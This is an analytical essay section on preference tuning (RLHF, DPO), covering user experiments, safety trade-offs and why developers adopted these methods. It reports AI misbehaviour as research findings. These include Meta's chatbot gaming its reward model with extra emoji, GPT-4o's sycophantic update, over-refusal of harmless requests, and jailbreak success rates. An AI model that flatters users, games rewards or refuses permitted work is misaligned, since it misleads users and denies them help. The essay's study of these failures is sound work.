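Singh and colleagues also found that training a model on data from the Arena more than doubled its win rate on a test designed to resemble the Arena. Large companies receive much more of this data than the makers of open models do. A high rank can therefore mean that a company has learned what Arena visitors vote for, which may differ from what its customers want.

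### Experiments on customers

Chai Research, whose app lets people chat with artificial friends and fictional characters, published an early experiment on its customers. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, on novels and other literature. They then trained a small reward model on records of how users had reacted to earlier answers. For each message, the chatbot wrote four answers and the app showed the user the one with the highest reward score.

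The company split new users into groups of at least 10,000 and followed them for 30 days. One group used the chatbot without a reward model. The others used the same chatbot with reward models trained to predict different reactions. The table compares these groups with the first.

| Reaction that the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in users still active on day 30 |
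|---|---|---|
| The user continues the conversation | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user does not ask for a different answer | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The changes are relative, so if 100 users would otherwise have been active on day 30, about 130 would be active with the best reward model. The margin of error is about 4.5 points, so the effect on retention is clear in all three groups.

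The reward model that lengthened conversations the most did the least to bring users back, so a company that judged its chatbot by conversation length would have chosen the worst reward model for retention. This mistake is easy to make because conversation length can be measured within hours, while retention takes a month.

The experiment supports only part of the case for RLHF. Chai Research used the reward model to select answers but never trained the chatbot on it. The data were users' reactions to single answers rather than comparisons between two. The company was also testing its own product, and it published the paper with the placeholder "X%" still in place of some results.

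Meta later ran live experiments on a chatbot that it did train this way. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of a model for social chat on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta trained each version from Llama 3.1 with SFT, a small amount of DPO and then reinforcement learning, using a reward model trained mainly on paid annotators' choices. After the public launch in July 2024, Meta compared each new version with the previous one for seven days, typically giving each to 10% of users.

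Seven of the eight versions released after the launch increased use. The largest gains were 8.8% in breadth, which measures how regularly people chat, and 19.4% in depth, which measures how much they chat when they do. These gains include the effects of everything that changed between versions. The ninth version, for example, let users ask for pictures, which by itself raised breadth by 1.7%.

Two of Meta's other experiments isolate choices within preference tuning, because both models started from the same checkpoint:

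- Training on prompts from the latest version's users, instead of prompts from users of older versions, raised depth by 10.6% and breadth by 1.6%.
- Replacing online DPO with GRPO raised breadth by 1.52%.

These results show that the details of preference tuning can affect how much people use a product. Both models in each comparison had been trained with reinforcement learning, so the results don't measure how much preference tuning adds to SFT.

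The one failure, the twelfth version, shows how a reward model can mislead a developer. On user prompts, the reward model scored that version's answers higher than the previous version's 70.7% of the time, compared with 50–65% for successful versions. But breadth barely changed and depth fell by 2.9%. Nie and colleagues concluded that the model had learned to exploit errors in the reward model, for example by using far more emoji. They now treat a reward-model win rate above 65% as a warning.

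Meta's chatbot got worse at other tasks as it became more engaging. The seventh version scored 50.5% on a test of difficult mathematics, compared with 68.0% for Meta's general-purpose Llama model of the same size, and 66.6% on a programming test, compared with 86.0%. This may not matter to people who want to chat with a fictional character, but it makes engagement a poor measure of ability.

The experiment closest to a direct comparison with SFT took place on RedNote, a Chinese social media platform whose search page displays answers written by a language model. *Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences* (2026) describes a test in which some users got a model trained with reinforcement learning while others kept the existing SFT model. Each experimental group received 10% of the traffic. The paper reports substantial improvements in all the main measures of engagement, and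 suggests that users had less need to rephrase their searches. This result is more relevant to a general assistant than those from companion apps, because people search to find something out. But the training used several rewards, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of learning from preferences.

Experiments on live products can mislead too, because users change what they ask in response to what the model does well, a problem that *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) analyzes. If the old model was bad at mathematics, its users have probably stopped asking it mathematical questions, so a new model that is better at mathematics may show no advantage until they try again. A model can also raise its scores by encouraging users to send prompts it handles well. Some effects are due to novelty and wear off. A seven-day test is more exposed to these problems than Chai Research's 30-day one.

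### When approval makes the product worse

Companies can also train on their users' approval instead of hiring judges. Meta tried this with its Meta AI assistant, where users can attach a heart to an answer they like. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict these hearts and added it to the existing rewards for helpfulness and safety. They tested three versions on real users, with at least a million prompts for each.

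| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | n/a | n/a | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Users gave hearts to about 0.1% of answers, so a 28% increase means about 28 extra hearts per 100,000 answers. The helpfulness scores come from a reward model trained on expert annotators' judgements. Helpfulness and safety both declined in the paper's results, although its introduction states that the method maintained them.

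Users tend to give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so the model learned to produce endings and used the word "bye" more often. In some conversations, the version with the highest weight repeatedly said goodbye to a user who was still typing. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions. Answers became more cheerful but hardly changed in length, so correcting for length would not have caught the problem.

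Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because users who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be active in the second week. But this is only a correlation, and satisfaction may lead people both to give hearts and to return. Han and colleagues didn't report whether the extra hearts in their experiment brought anyone back. All three versions had already been preference-tuned, so the experiment also can't show whether preference tuning is better than SFT.

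OpenAI had a similar problem on a much larger scale. On 25 April 2025 it released an update that made GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, agreed with their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later, after many complaints.

In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that a ChatGPT update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It thought that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The update had done well in OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it in a live experiment seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test specifically for sycophancy and released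 the update.

A model can win a comparison judged by real customers and still be a worse product. A single flattering answer is pleasant, and a user who rates it highly is being honest. The harm appears over many conversations, when the user acts on the praise or can no longer trust it, so thumbs-up ratings and preference pairs don't record it.

### How strong the evidence of product gain is

The best public evidence that preference tuning improves a general assistant is still InstructGPT's 73% win rate against its own SFT version. This is good evidence because people compared the answers and the prompts came from customers. But the win rate measures which answers people preferred to read, and a company needs to know whether customers will keep using the product or pay for it.

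Experiments by Chai Research and Meta show fairly convincingly that a company can increase the use of a companion chatbot by rewarding replies that get the right reactions from users. These apps mainly sell enjoyable conversation, so the gain may be smaller for an assistant that people use for programming or office work. None of these experiments randomly assigned users of a general assistant to either an SFT model or the same model after preference tuning.

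Large companies probably know more about the effects of preference tuning than they publish. Meta ran a live experiment for every update of its social chatbot, and OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update shows that OpenAI also tests new models on users. The teams that made Zephyr and Tülu 2 had no comparable product to test on. Their evidence was a gain of a few points on tests judged by GPT-4, and part of that gain came from longer answers.

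## Models that took the method without the safety training

A developer can get gains like these from judges who ask only which answer is more helpful. Preference tuning works with any set of judgements, and those judgements determine what the model learns. Suppose someone asks for a scam email requesting $10,000, and one answer is the email and the other a refusal. A judge looking for helpfulness picks the email, and a judge looking for safety picks the refusal. The loss function and the code are the same, but the two judgements push the model in opposite directions. *CompassDPO* (2026) introduces a variant of DPO for safety training, which also beat ordinary DPO when used to train a small Llama model on pairs about helpfulness.

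If a dataset records judgements of both helpfulness and harmlessness, the developer has to decide which one counts. *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors* (2025) describes a rule that puts safety first. If both answers are harmless, the more helpful one becomes the chosen answer. Otherwise, the harmlessness judgement decides. UltraFeedback has no harmlessness scores, so developers can't apply this rule to it directly. *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (2025) lists toxicity, stereotypes and privacy among the risks that the dataset does not adequately address.

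### How Meta combined two rewards

For Llama 2-Chat, Meta collected safety judgements separately. Annotators wrote prompts meant to provoke an unsafe answer, following instructions that covered risk categories, such as crime or unqualified medical advice, and styles of attack, such as role play or deliberate misspelling. They then picked the safest of several answers. In 18% of the resulting pairs only the chosen answer was safe, in 47% both were safe, and in 35% neither was.

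Touvron and colleagues trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety, because the two goals can conflict and a single model might do badly at both. The safety model predicted 64.5% of the annotators' choices on safety pairs but only 56.2% on helpfulness pairs. The helpfulness model did about equally well on both (62.8% on safety pairs and 63.2% on helpfulness pairs), perhaps because its training data included some of the safety pairs.

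Reinforcement learning needs a single number, so Meta combined the safety score R_s and the helpfulness score R_h, which both run from 0 to 1, with this rule:

R = R_s if the prompt has a safety tag or R_s < 0.15

R = R_h otherwise

Meta tagged prompts that might lead to unsafe answers. The moon-landing prompt would have no tag, so if the rocket answer scored 0.9 for safety and 0.7 for helpfulness, its reward would be 0.7. If its safety score were 0.1, the reward would be 0.1, however helpful the answer was. The request for a scam email would be tagged, so only the safety score would count. Before training on these rewards, Meta converted them to an unbounded scale and normalized them.

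The 0.15 threshold was a compromise. On Meta's safety test set, 89% of the answers below it were unsafe, but only 55% of all the unsafe answers fell below it.

Meta also tested whether safety data made the model less helpful. It trained six versions of the model on the same set of about 900,000 helpfulness examples, adding anywhere from none to all of about 100,000 safety examples. As safety data increased, average safety scores rose considerably and average helpfulness scores stayed about the same. Touvron and colleagues suspect that they already had enough helpfulness data to prevent a decline. These scores came from Meta's own reward models, so they don't show whether users would have noticed a difference.

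### What Zephyr left out

Tunstall and colleagues wrote that they were mainly concerned with helpfulness and that their work on Zephyr "does not consider safety considerations", such as whether the model produces harmful output or gives illegal advice. They explained that their method relied entirely on the output of existing models, and they thought suitable safety data would be harder to put together this way. They called safety an important subject for future work. Harmlessness was at least a stated aim of their group at Hugging Face, which was known as the Helpful, Honest, Harmless, Huggy team.

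Their filtering of the supervised data also favored helpfulness. The filters removed stock disclaimers. Refusals often contain similar phrases, so the filters could have removed some refusals too, but the paper doesn't say whether they did.

### Toxic output in the Tülu 2 tests

In the Tülu 2 paper, Ivison and colleagues tested Zephyr, Llama 2-Chat and their own models on ToxiGen, which measures how often a model produces toxic text about groups of people.

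| Model | Base model | Toxic output (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B | Mistral 7B | 64.0 |
| Tülu 2 7B, SFT only | Llama 2 7B | 7.0 |
| Tülu 2 7B, SFT and DPO | Llama 2 7B | 0.5 |
| Llama 2-Chat 7B | Llama 2 7B | 0.0 |

The table doesn't show whether DPO itself makes models more or less toxic. Zephyr, which was trained with DPO, was more toxic than Llama 2-Chat, but Tülu 2 was less toxic with DPO than without it. Tülu 2 reused Zephyr's preference pairs and DPO settings, yet after DPO, Zephyr produced toxic text 64% of the time and Tülu 2 did so 0.5% of the time. Much of that difference must come from something else, possibly their different base models or supervised data.

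Supervised data alone can have a large effect on toxicity. Ivison and colleagues also fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on two other datasets, without preference tuning. Its output was toxic 12.6% of the time with ShareGPT conversations and 39.9% with the data from the first version of Tülu, compared with 7.0% with Tülu 2's data.

The drop from 7.0% to 0.5% is better evidence about DPO, because it compares the same model before and after. In this case, training on UltraFeedback reduced toxic output even though nobody had scored the answers for harm. The larger Tülu 2 models already had low toxicity rates, which fell from 1.7% to 1.1% and from 0.5% to 0.2%. The comparison includes no version of Zephyr from before DPO, so it can't show whether DPO made Zephyr more or less toxic. ToxiGen also covers only one kind of harm, so a model that produces no toxic language may still write a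 scam email.

### Whether general preference data makes models safer

Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024), in *More RLHF, More Trust?*, tested this more broadly, on three Pythia models with 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters and the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA. They fine-tuned each model on the chosen answers from about 100,000 of Anthropic's HH-RLHF pairs, then trained it further on the pairs, separately with PPO and with DPO. The table gives the change from the original models, averaged across all four and both methods.

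| Measure | Change | Stage with the most effect |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity of generated text | Negligible | SFT raised it slightly, then PPO and DPO lowered it |
| Agreement with stereotypes | +150% | SFT |
| Failure to recognize immoral actions | −31% | SFT, then PPO and DPO |
| Accuracy on TruthfulQA | −25% | SFT |
| Leaks of private information | +12% | PPO and DPO |

The toxicity result shows how the two stages use the same data differently. An automatic detector rated 5.7% of the chosen answers and 8.6% of the rejected ones as highly toxic. SFT trains the model to imitate the chosen answers, including the toxic ones, whereas PPO and DPO train it on the difference between chosen and rejected answers, which favors less toxic text.

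The results for stereotypes and ethics are harder to interpret, because a model that became more inclined to say yes would look both more biased and more ethical. In the stereotype test, the model read a prejudiced statement and said whether it agreed, so "yes" counted as bias. In the ethics test, the model read about an action and said whether it was against human morality. Every action was wrong, so "yes" was always correct. Li and colleagues attribute the rise in bias to a greater tendency to agree with the user, and the same tendency could explain at least part of the improvement on the ethics test.

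Helpfulness and safety conflict more directly in the privacy test. A user tells the model something private, stresses that it must stay private, and then asks the model to reveal it. Li and colleagues suggest that the model learns from preference data to comply with the latest request.

Li and colleagues call their data general-purpose, but HH-RLHF contains many judgements about harmlessness, so the study can't show what happens when a developer trains on helpfulness alone. Most of the change in bias and truthfulness also came from SFT rather than preference tuning. Still, the results are a good reason not to assume that a model is safe just because its developer used RLHF.

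A newer example is more favorable to general preference data. Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026), in *Apertus v1.5 Technical Report*, found that DPO raised average safety scores by 3.9 points for the 8-billion-parameter Apertus model and 5.4 points for the 70-billion-parameter one. In the smaller model's training, Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B served as the judge and scored answers only for helpfulness. But some of the prompts were about safety, and Alibaba's training may have taught the judge to score a refusal as the more helpful answer to a dangerous request.

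Other judges can have the opposite effect. For example, DPO on the votes of Chatbot Arena visitors made Tülu 2 less safe. General preference data can therefore make a model safer or less safe, depending on what the judges preferred.

### Refusing harmless requests

Developers have a commercial reason to be careful with safety data. *The Refusal--Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) notes that stronger safety training can make a model refuse harmless requests, which is called *over-refusal*. Someone who asks how to kill a process on a computer and is refused because the question sounds violent has reason to try another product. The tests XSTest and OR-Bench measure over-refusal with harmless prompts that contain alarming words.

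Meta found that over-refusal was rare in ordinary use. Even when trained on all of Meta's safety data, Llama 2-Chat wrongly refused about 0.05% of the prompts in Meta's helpfulness test. It refused far more often on a set of 210 harmless prompts designed to look dangerous, such as a request for a recipe for Christmas Crack, a sweet. On both sets, the rate rose as Meta added safety data.

Apertus 1.5 became much more cautious between SFT and the end of training. On the hard part of OR-Bench, which tests for over-refusal, the smaller model's refusal rate rose from 3.6% to 81.5%, and the larger model's rose from 2.9% to 67.6%. Xu, Turki and colleagues caution that some of these prompts deserve a refusal, so the rise is more informative than the final rates. Most of the rise came from DPO. A developer who relies on another company's model as the judge may therefore get a lot of over-refusal without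 intending to.

How a developer combines safety and helpfulness scores can also encourage refusals. Under Meta's rule, the helpfulness score didn't count for tagged prompts, so a bare refusal could receive the same reward as a careful answer if the safety model scored both equally. Meta partly offset this by telling annotators that a good answer should explain the risks and, if possible, offer further information.

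*When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) describes a more direct remedy. It uses one model to score how helpful each answer is and another to score how harmful it is, then chooses a safe answer that does well on both scores. This makes a short refusal less likely to be chosen when there is also a safe and informative answer.

### What safety training costs in capability

*Equilibrate RLHF* (2025) reports that a model's general capabilities tend to decline as the amount of safety data grows. For prompts that hide a malicious purpose behind innocent wording, safety improved with more data at first and then levelled off.

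The Apertus 1.5 team faced this trade-off with a recent model that can write out its reasoning before it answers. The final stage trains the model on criticism based on the project's charter. When the model criticized itself, it followed the charter better than when Qwen3.6-27B was the judge (a win rate of 73.2%, compared with 67.4%). But self-criticism also lowered its mathematics performance by roughly 3%, so the team chose Qwen to protect a skill that users care about.

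The Apertus team left this stage out of the 70-billion-parameter model because it had reduced performance in early experiments, most visibly at mathematics. After the release, the team found that an inconsistent tokenizer setting had caused most of this apparent tradeoff between safety and ability. With the setting corrected, the stage improved charter alignment by 2.4% and coding by 1.1%, while chat ability fell by 1.2% and most other abilities stayed the same.

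The training took little compute. For the smaller model, the charter stage used 8,354 prompts and took two hours on 32 nodes with four GPUs each, or 256 GPU-hours.

### Why many developers added safety data anyway

Unlike Zephyr, Llama 2-Chat, which came out three months earlier, had extensive safety training. Meta had a technical reason to provide it, because it had deliberately left toxic text in the training data for its base models. It wanted them to be useful for tasks such as detecting hate speech, and it worried that aggressive filtering would also remove text about some groups of people. When Meta tested the 70-billion-parameter base model on ToxiGen, the model produced toxic text 24.6% of the time. Touvron and colleagues therefore advised developers to use the base models in products only after significant safety tuning.

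More recent open projects also include safety data, though sometimes not much. The prompts in Olmo 3's preference data cover safety alongside mathematics, programming and other subjects, and the Apertus team reused most of these prompts. Only about 16,000 of the 3.7 million examples in Apertus 1.5's supervised data (0.4%) are refusals and similar safety examples. The team left most safety training to later stages. The public institutions that run the project committed to following Swiss and European ethical and regulatory standards.

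Results vary widely among current open-weight models. Xu, Turki and colleagues tested several on HarmBench, using a mix of direct harmful requests and *jailbreaks*, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training.

| Model | Harmful requests that succeeded (%) |
|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 9B | 1.6 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 21.0 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 26.5 |
| Apertus 1.5 70B | 29.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 39.2 |

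The smaller Apertus model complied with 1.3% of the direct requests but 31.5% of the jailbreaks. Anyone who downloads the weights can also train the refusals away. Xu, Turki and colleagues accept that its safety training can be defeated. They designed the post-training to make the model safe in ordinary use, and they regard its limited capabilities as the main protection against deliberate misuse.

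## Was product gain the reason for adoption?

Zephyr's developers evidently adopted preference tuning because it made models more helpful, since they left out the safety data. But product improvement can't have been enough on its own to make RLHF and DPO spread, because OpenAI had published strong evidence of the improvement more than a year before open developers used RLHF.

In the meantime, the methods also became easier to copy, public leaderboards showed their benefits, and ChatGPT gave smaller developers a leading laboratory's example to imitate.

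### Testing the explanations against the lags

Each explanation predicts something different about when developers should have adopted a method and who should have gone first.

| Explanation | When adoption should come | Who should go first |
|---|---|---|
| Product gain | Soon after good evidence of the gain | Companies with customers |
| Low cost of copying | When cheap code, data and settings appear | Rich developers, then small teams as the cost falls |
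| Visible scores | After a public leaderboard starts to reward the method | Developers who compete on that leaderboard |
| Imitation of leaders | After a leading laboratory's visible success | Developers who want to match that laboratory |

Companies with customers behaved as the product-gain explanation predicts. OpenAI was already selling models trained on human feedback when it published the InstructGPT paper, and Anthropic soon had such models too. Open developers could read the same paper but took 13 to 16 months to follow, probably because the gain was worth less to many of them. A university group that gives its model away earns nothing when people like the answers better. Meta, by contrast, wanted a model that could replace ChatGPT and spent heavily to get one.

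The difficulty of implementing PPO also held open developers back. OpenAI published its summarization results in 2020, including how they improved with model size. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues, March 2024) was the first open reproduction of that pattern, and it lists more than 20 details that a developer has to get right. Lewis Tunstall, the Zephyr paper's first author, was a coauthor, so PPO took work even for people who already knew preference tuning well. DPO needed far less of this work, and small teams took it up quickly once they had Zephyr's data and settings.

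But developers who cared only about cost would not have moved to DPO, because fine-tuning on ChatGPT conversations, as Vicuna's developers did, was even cheaper. Those who went on to preference tuning must have expected some benefit from the extra effort.

Teams without customers often adopted RLHF or DPO to get better scores. DPO raised Tülu 2's AlpacaEval results far more than its scores for knowledge or reasoning, as we would expect if developers chose methods by their effect on chat leaderboards. But tests that use GPT-4 as the judge can't explain what OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2022, because GPT-4 came out in March 2023. This explanation is also hard to separate from product gain, because a leaderboard was the closest thing that teams without customers had to a market.

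If imitation of leaders drove adoption, we should measure the lag from ChatGPT's success in November 2022, not from the paper. By that measure, StableVicuna took five months and Llama 2-Chat about eight, which is close to DPO's lags. GRPO also became famous only after DeepSeek-R1 had made it look impressive. DPO fits this explanation less well. When Tülu 2 came out, Lambert knew of no company that had trained a commercial API model with DPO, so small teams were copying one another rather than a leading closed laboratory.

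None of the four explanations accounts for the adoption of all three methods. Product gain is a reason to want preference tuning, and falling costs best explain why small teams adopted DPO when they did.

### Better base models in the same months

Strong open base models, such as LLaMA and Mistral 7B, came out over the same period and could have produced much of this pattern even without cheaper methods.

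A stronger base model makes preference tuning more worthwhile. Huang and colleagues found that the gains from RLHF grew with model size, and their 2.8- and 6.9-billion-parameter models outperformed OpenAI's released 1.3-billion-parameter model. Lambert says the choice of preference-tuning algorithm matters far less than the base model and the data. Open developers in 2022 may therefore have reasonably judged that their models would make poor assistants however they tuned them.

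The lack of a good base model can't be the full explanation, because small models gained from RLHF too. OpenAI's labelers had preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3, and open models larger than 1.3 billion parameters, such as GPT-J, already existed. The lack of a good base model explains why nobody built an open rival to ChatGPT in 2022, but not why so few people tried for a more modest improvement.

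We can partly separate the effects of cost and base models by looking at a period when the base model stayed the same. Llama 2 was available from July 2023. UltraFeedback and Zephyr's settings appeared in October, and in November the Allen Institute used both to successfully train Tülu 2 on Llama 2 with DPO. This suggests that cost, rather than the base model, caused the final delay. But this is a single project, and any team needs a few months to do the work, so I wouldn't put much weight on it alone.

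### The dispute over ChatGPT

Safety researchers disagreed about how much RLHF had added to products. In his 2023 account, Christiano answered critics who thought his work had hastened dangerous AI. He argued that RLHF mattered little to companies' income at that point, because imitation learning worked nearly as well and cruder fixes could deal with many obvious faults. He expected RLHF to matter more over time, but thought other people would have built it by then anyway.

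Oliver Habryka, who runs an online forum popular with safety researchers, found this hard to believe so soon after ChatGPT's success. He thought RLHF was almost the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. In his view, the biggest problem with earlier chatbots was that they said controversial things, and RLHF let a company control this much more finely than writing example answers did. He also doubted that others would have done the work. By the time of ChatGPT, he said, the only other laboratory focused on capabilities that had set up its own RLHF pipeline was Anthropic, which largely consisted of the same people.

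Christiano replied that ChatGPT differed from GPT-3 in more important ways. It had a better base model, OpenAI had trained it to hold a conversation, and it was much easier for ordinary people to try. Most people also hadn't noticed how good language models had become. He expected that supervised fine-tuning on good dialogues would have had a very similar effect.

Habryka and Christiano disagreed less about ChatGPT's effect on AI investment than they first seemed to. Habryka estimated that it had brought in about $10 billion of extra investment, which Christiano thought absurd until he learned that Habryka was counting all AI spending, roughly $200–500 billion a year. Christiano was then willing to accept an increase of 2–5%. These are rough guesses made in conversation, and neither of them had data on what investors would have done without ChatGPT.

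### Text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003

Christiano pointed to two OpenAI models that seemed to offer a direct test. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 with supervised fine-tuning and text-davinci-003, released two days before ChatGPT, with PPO and a reward model. Christiano had seen comparisons suggesting that text-davinci-003 was a real but modest improvement.

Scale AI's *How Much Better is OpenAI’s Newest GPT-3 Model?* reports a test in which both models labelled 250 Yelp reviews as positive, negative or neutral. With four labelled examples in the prompt, the older model was right 91.6% of the time and the newer one 87.2%, a difference of 11 reviews that could be chance. Without examples, the newer model's accuracy was more than 30% higher than the older one's, and about the same as the older one's with examples. The newer model also wrote poems that rhymed, which the older one mostly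 failed to do.

Scale AI found that the newer model's summaries were about 65% longer than the older model's. Its one-sentence summaries averaged 42 words, compared with 23 for the older model. Human judges preferred the newer model's explanations about 75% of the time, though the older model had one example in its prompt and the newer one had none.

RLHF seems to have made the model much easier to use, at least for people who type a plain request without examples, as most do. It may not have added to what the model knows. Jan Leike of OpenAI said, in The Decoder's *GPT-3.5*, that text-davinci-003 "scores higher on human preference ratings without being fundamentally more capable" than its base model. For a company selling a chatbot, ease of use is a product gain even if the model's knowledge doesn't improve.

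The comparison has several weaknesses. Scale AI supplied the human feedback for the newer model, so it had an interest in the result. OpenAI may also have used different data for the two models. And text-davinci-002 was trained partly on model-written answers that human labelers had given the highest rating, so its training already used human judgements of quality. The test therefore compares two ways of using human feedback, and can't show what a company could have achieved with human-written examples alone.

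Habryka instead compared ChatGPT with Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney. He relied on another forum member's guess that Microsoft had trained Sydney without RLHF, and he thought Sydney behaved too badly to be a viable product. Someone replied that Microsoft had simply trained Sydney poorly, since it often repeated itself and text-davinci-002, which was trained without RLHF, did not.

### Later evidence on each side

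John Schulman, who led the creation of ChatGPT and had co-invented PPO, gave evidence for both sides in a 2024 interview with Dwarkesh Patel. He confirmed that ChatGPT was built on GPT-3.5, which had finished training early in 2022 and was already good at language and code. This contradicts Habryka's claim that RLHF was nearly the only difference from GPT-3. Schulman also thought the chat format had helped a great deal. Labelers found it hard to say what counted as a good completion of a text, but they had an intuitive sense of how a helpful robot should behave, so the model had a more coherent character.

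Patel asked whether an outsider could have made ChatGPT with OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. Schulman said that someone with access to GPT-3.5 could have come fairly close, but not with a single round of training on human-written answers, because a model has trouble fitting even good answers exactly. The outsider would have needed several rounds in which people edited the model's own answers, which he said looks a bit more like reinforcement learning. He also thought the instruction-following model OpenAI had trained with reinforcement learning shortly before ChatGPT would have come fairly close if given a chat interface, although it was less accurate about facts and its own limits.

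On this account, Christiano was right that a company could have done without PPO, but so was Habryka that simple imitation would not have been enough, because the substitute for PPO still needed people to repeatedly correct the model's own output.

The open models of late 2023 fit this middle position. Imitation alone had made Zephyr a decent assistant, and DPO made it a noticeably better one. But these results overstate what imitation can do without human feedback, because the answers Zephyr imitated came from an OpenAI model that had learned from human feedback. We don't know how good open chat models would have been by then if nobody had used RLHF to produce such answers.

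It is harder to judge whether someone else would have built RLHF soon. Dan Hendrycks and Mantas Mazeika's *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) notes that recommendation, advertising, search and translation systems already learned from human reactions. But open developers took over a year to produce anything similar to InstructGPT, even with a full published description of it. A company that had to work out the method itself might have taken considerably longer. I think Christiano is probably right that RLHF would have arrived anyway, but the lags suggest a delay of years rather than months.

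### A simple rule for adoption

We can combine gain and cost in a simple rule. A developer adopts a method when

G + R > C + L

where G is the product gain, R the reputational and legal benefit, C the cost of putting the method into practice, and L the value of any capability the model loses. G is the gain over the best cheaper alternative. For a small team in early 2023, that alternative was fine-tuning on ChatGPT's answers, so RLHF had to beat Vicuna and not just a raw base model.

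The rule is only an illustration, and I have invented all the numbers below. They are in thousands of dollars.

| Case | G | R | C | L | G + R − C − L | Adopts? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF in 2022, company with many customers | 2,000 | 100 | 500 | 20 | +1,580 | Yes |
| RLHF in 2022, small open team | 50 | 5 | 200 | 5 | −150 | No |
| DPO in late 2023, small open team | 45 | 5 | 10 | 5 | +35 | Yes |
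| Safety method with no product gain, small open team | 0 | 5 | 10 | 5 | −10 | No |

The company adopts RLHF at once because it can spread a large cost over many customers. The small team gains slightly less from DPO than it would from RLHF, but it adopts DPO because the cost has fallen from 200 to 10. It would adopt DPO at any cost below 45.

The safety method takes exactly as much effort to implement as DPO, and the team rejects it. If it took no effort, the team would only break even, because the reputational benefit (R) and the lost capability are both 5. Better software therefore can't make the method worth adopting on its own. Either the method has to reduce the model's capability less, or someone has to give the team a reason to want it. If a large customer insisted on the method and R rose to 20, the team would come out ahead by 5 after accounting for the implementation effort.

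R varies widely between developers. One participant in the ChatGPT dispute suggested that RLHF's main advantage over supervised fine-tuning was preventing bad answers, and that companies decide what to release largely by whether a model avoids them. If so, much of the benefit to a company like OpenAI or Meta was protection from scandal. A research group releasing a 7-billion-parameter model has much less to fear from bad publicity, which may be one reason Meta spent heavily on safety data and Zephyr's developers used none.

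The rule leaves out at least two things. First, developers don't know the gain, G, in advance, so they have to estimate it from other people's results. Leaderboards and ChatGPT's success probably encouraged adoption by raising those estimates. Second, some developers value safety for its own sake. The institutions behind Apertus had made public commitments about ethics, and such commitments can lead a developer to adopt a method even when the rule's total is negative.

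### What to expect for a method with no product gain

The four explanations lead to different advice for someone who has invented a safety method that users won't notice.

- **If product gain was decisive**, the method will rarely spread on its own. Its inventor should look for laws, customers' requirements or developers who already care about safety, because making it cheaper will achieve little.
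- **If cost was decisive**, the inventor should do what Hugging Face did for DPO and publish working code, clean data and tested settings. Developers may then use the method even for a small benefit, provided that it does little harm to the model's abilities.
- **If visible scores were decisive**, a safety result next to the chat score on a popular leaderboard would help. It would also invite the same tricks as chat scores. A model that refuses everything does perfectly on a test made up only of harmful requests, so the leaderboard would have to measure over-refusal as well.
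- **If imitation was decisive**, one leading laboratory that used the method openly could bring the rest along.

Developers who imitate a leader can choose which parts to copy, so imitation may not spread safety methods. Meta described Llama 2-Chat's safety training in detail three months before Zephyr's release, but Zephyr's developers did not copy it.

Hendrycks and Mazeika expected future developers to choose safety features by weighing costs against benefits, much as in the rule above, so they urged researchers to start reducing the costs early. They cited a report for the US Department of Defense which estimated that about 75% of safety-critical decisions come early in a system's development, and noted that safety features cost more when engineers add them late. They also argued that a crisis can change decisions quickly, and that people then turn to the ideas already available. An accident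 could therefore raise R suddenly. Developers might then adopt a method that already worked and cost little, even if they had ignored it for years.

### Would someone else have built it?

A method with a large product gain will spread easily, but for the same reason companies will probably pay someone to invent it. Safety researchers are needed to develop the methods with no product gain, which developers are unlikely to adopt.

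Hendrycks and Mazeika called increases in general ability that come as a side effect of safety work *capabilities externalities*, and used learning from preferences as an example. Users prefer smarter models, so training on their preferences about tasks can amount to making the model more intelligent. Because greater intelligence may make a model safer or more dangerous, and general capabilities already get plenty of attention, they thought safety researchers should leave that work to others and aim for safety improvements that would not have happened by default.

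As a test, they proposed measuring a method's effect on a safety goal and on general ability, then checking whether safety improves by more than the change in ability would predict. For example, more accurate image classifiers also tend to be better at spotting unfamiliar inputs. A method that raises both along the usual trend adds no safety beyond what greater accuracy would have brought anyway. For learning from preferences, they suggested training on lasting human values, such as friendship and knowledge, instead of judgements about how well a model does a task.

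Christiano answered that doing something sooner and more cleanly is worth a lot even if others would have done it eventually. For example, it is hard to persuade anyone to study how RLHF might fail if nobody has run it yet. One critic replied that the work achieved nothing if companies would have built RLHF anyway, and did harm by speeding up AI if they wouldn't have. Christiano rejected this dilemma because the work could bring forward both the benefits and the harms, so the question was which were larger.

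He conceded that most of the follow-up research he had in mind didn't work well on models of GPT-3's size, which weakens his case. Methods such as *debate*, in which AI systems argue and a person judges, needed models about a hundred times larger than he had expected before they became interesting. Researchers could therefore have waited for companies to develop RLHF and spent the time on approaches that worked at a smaller scale.

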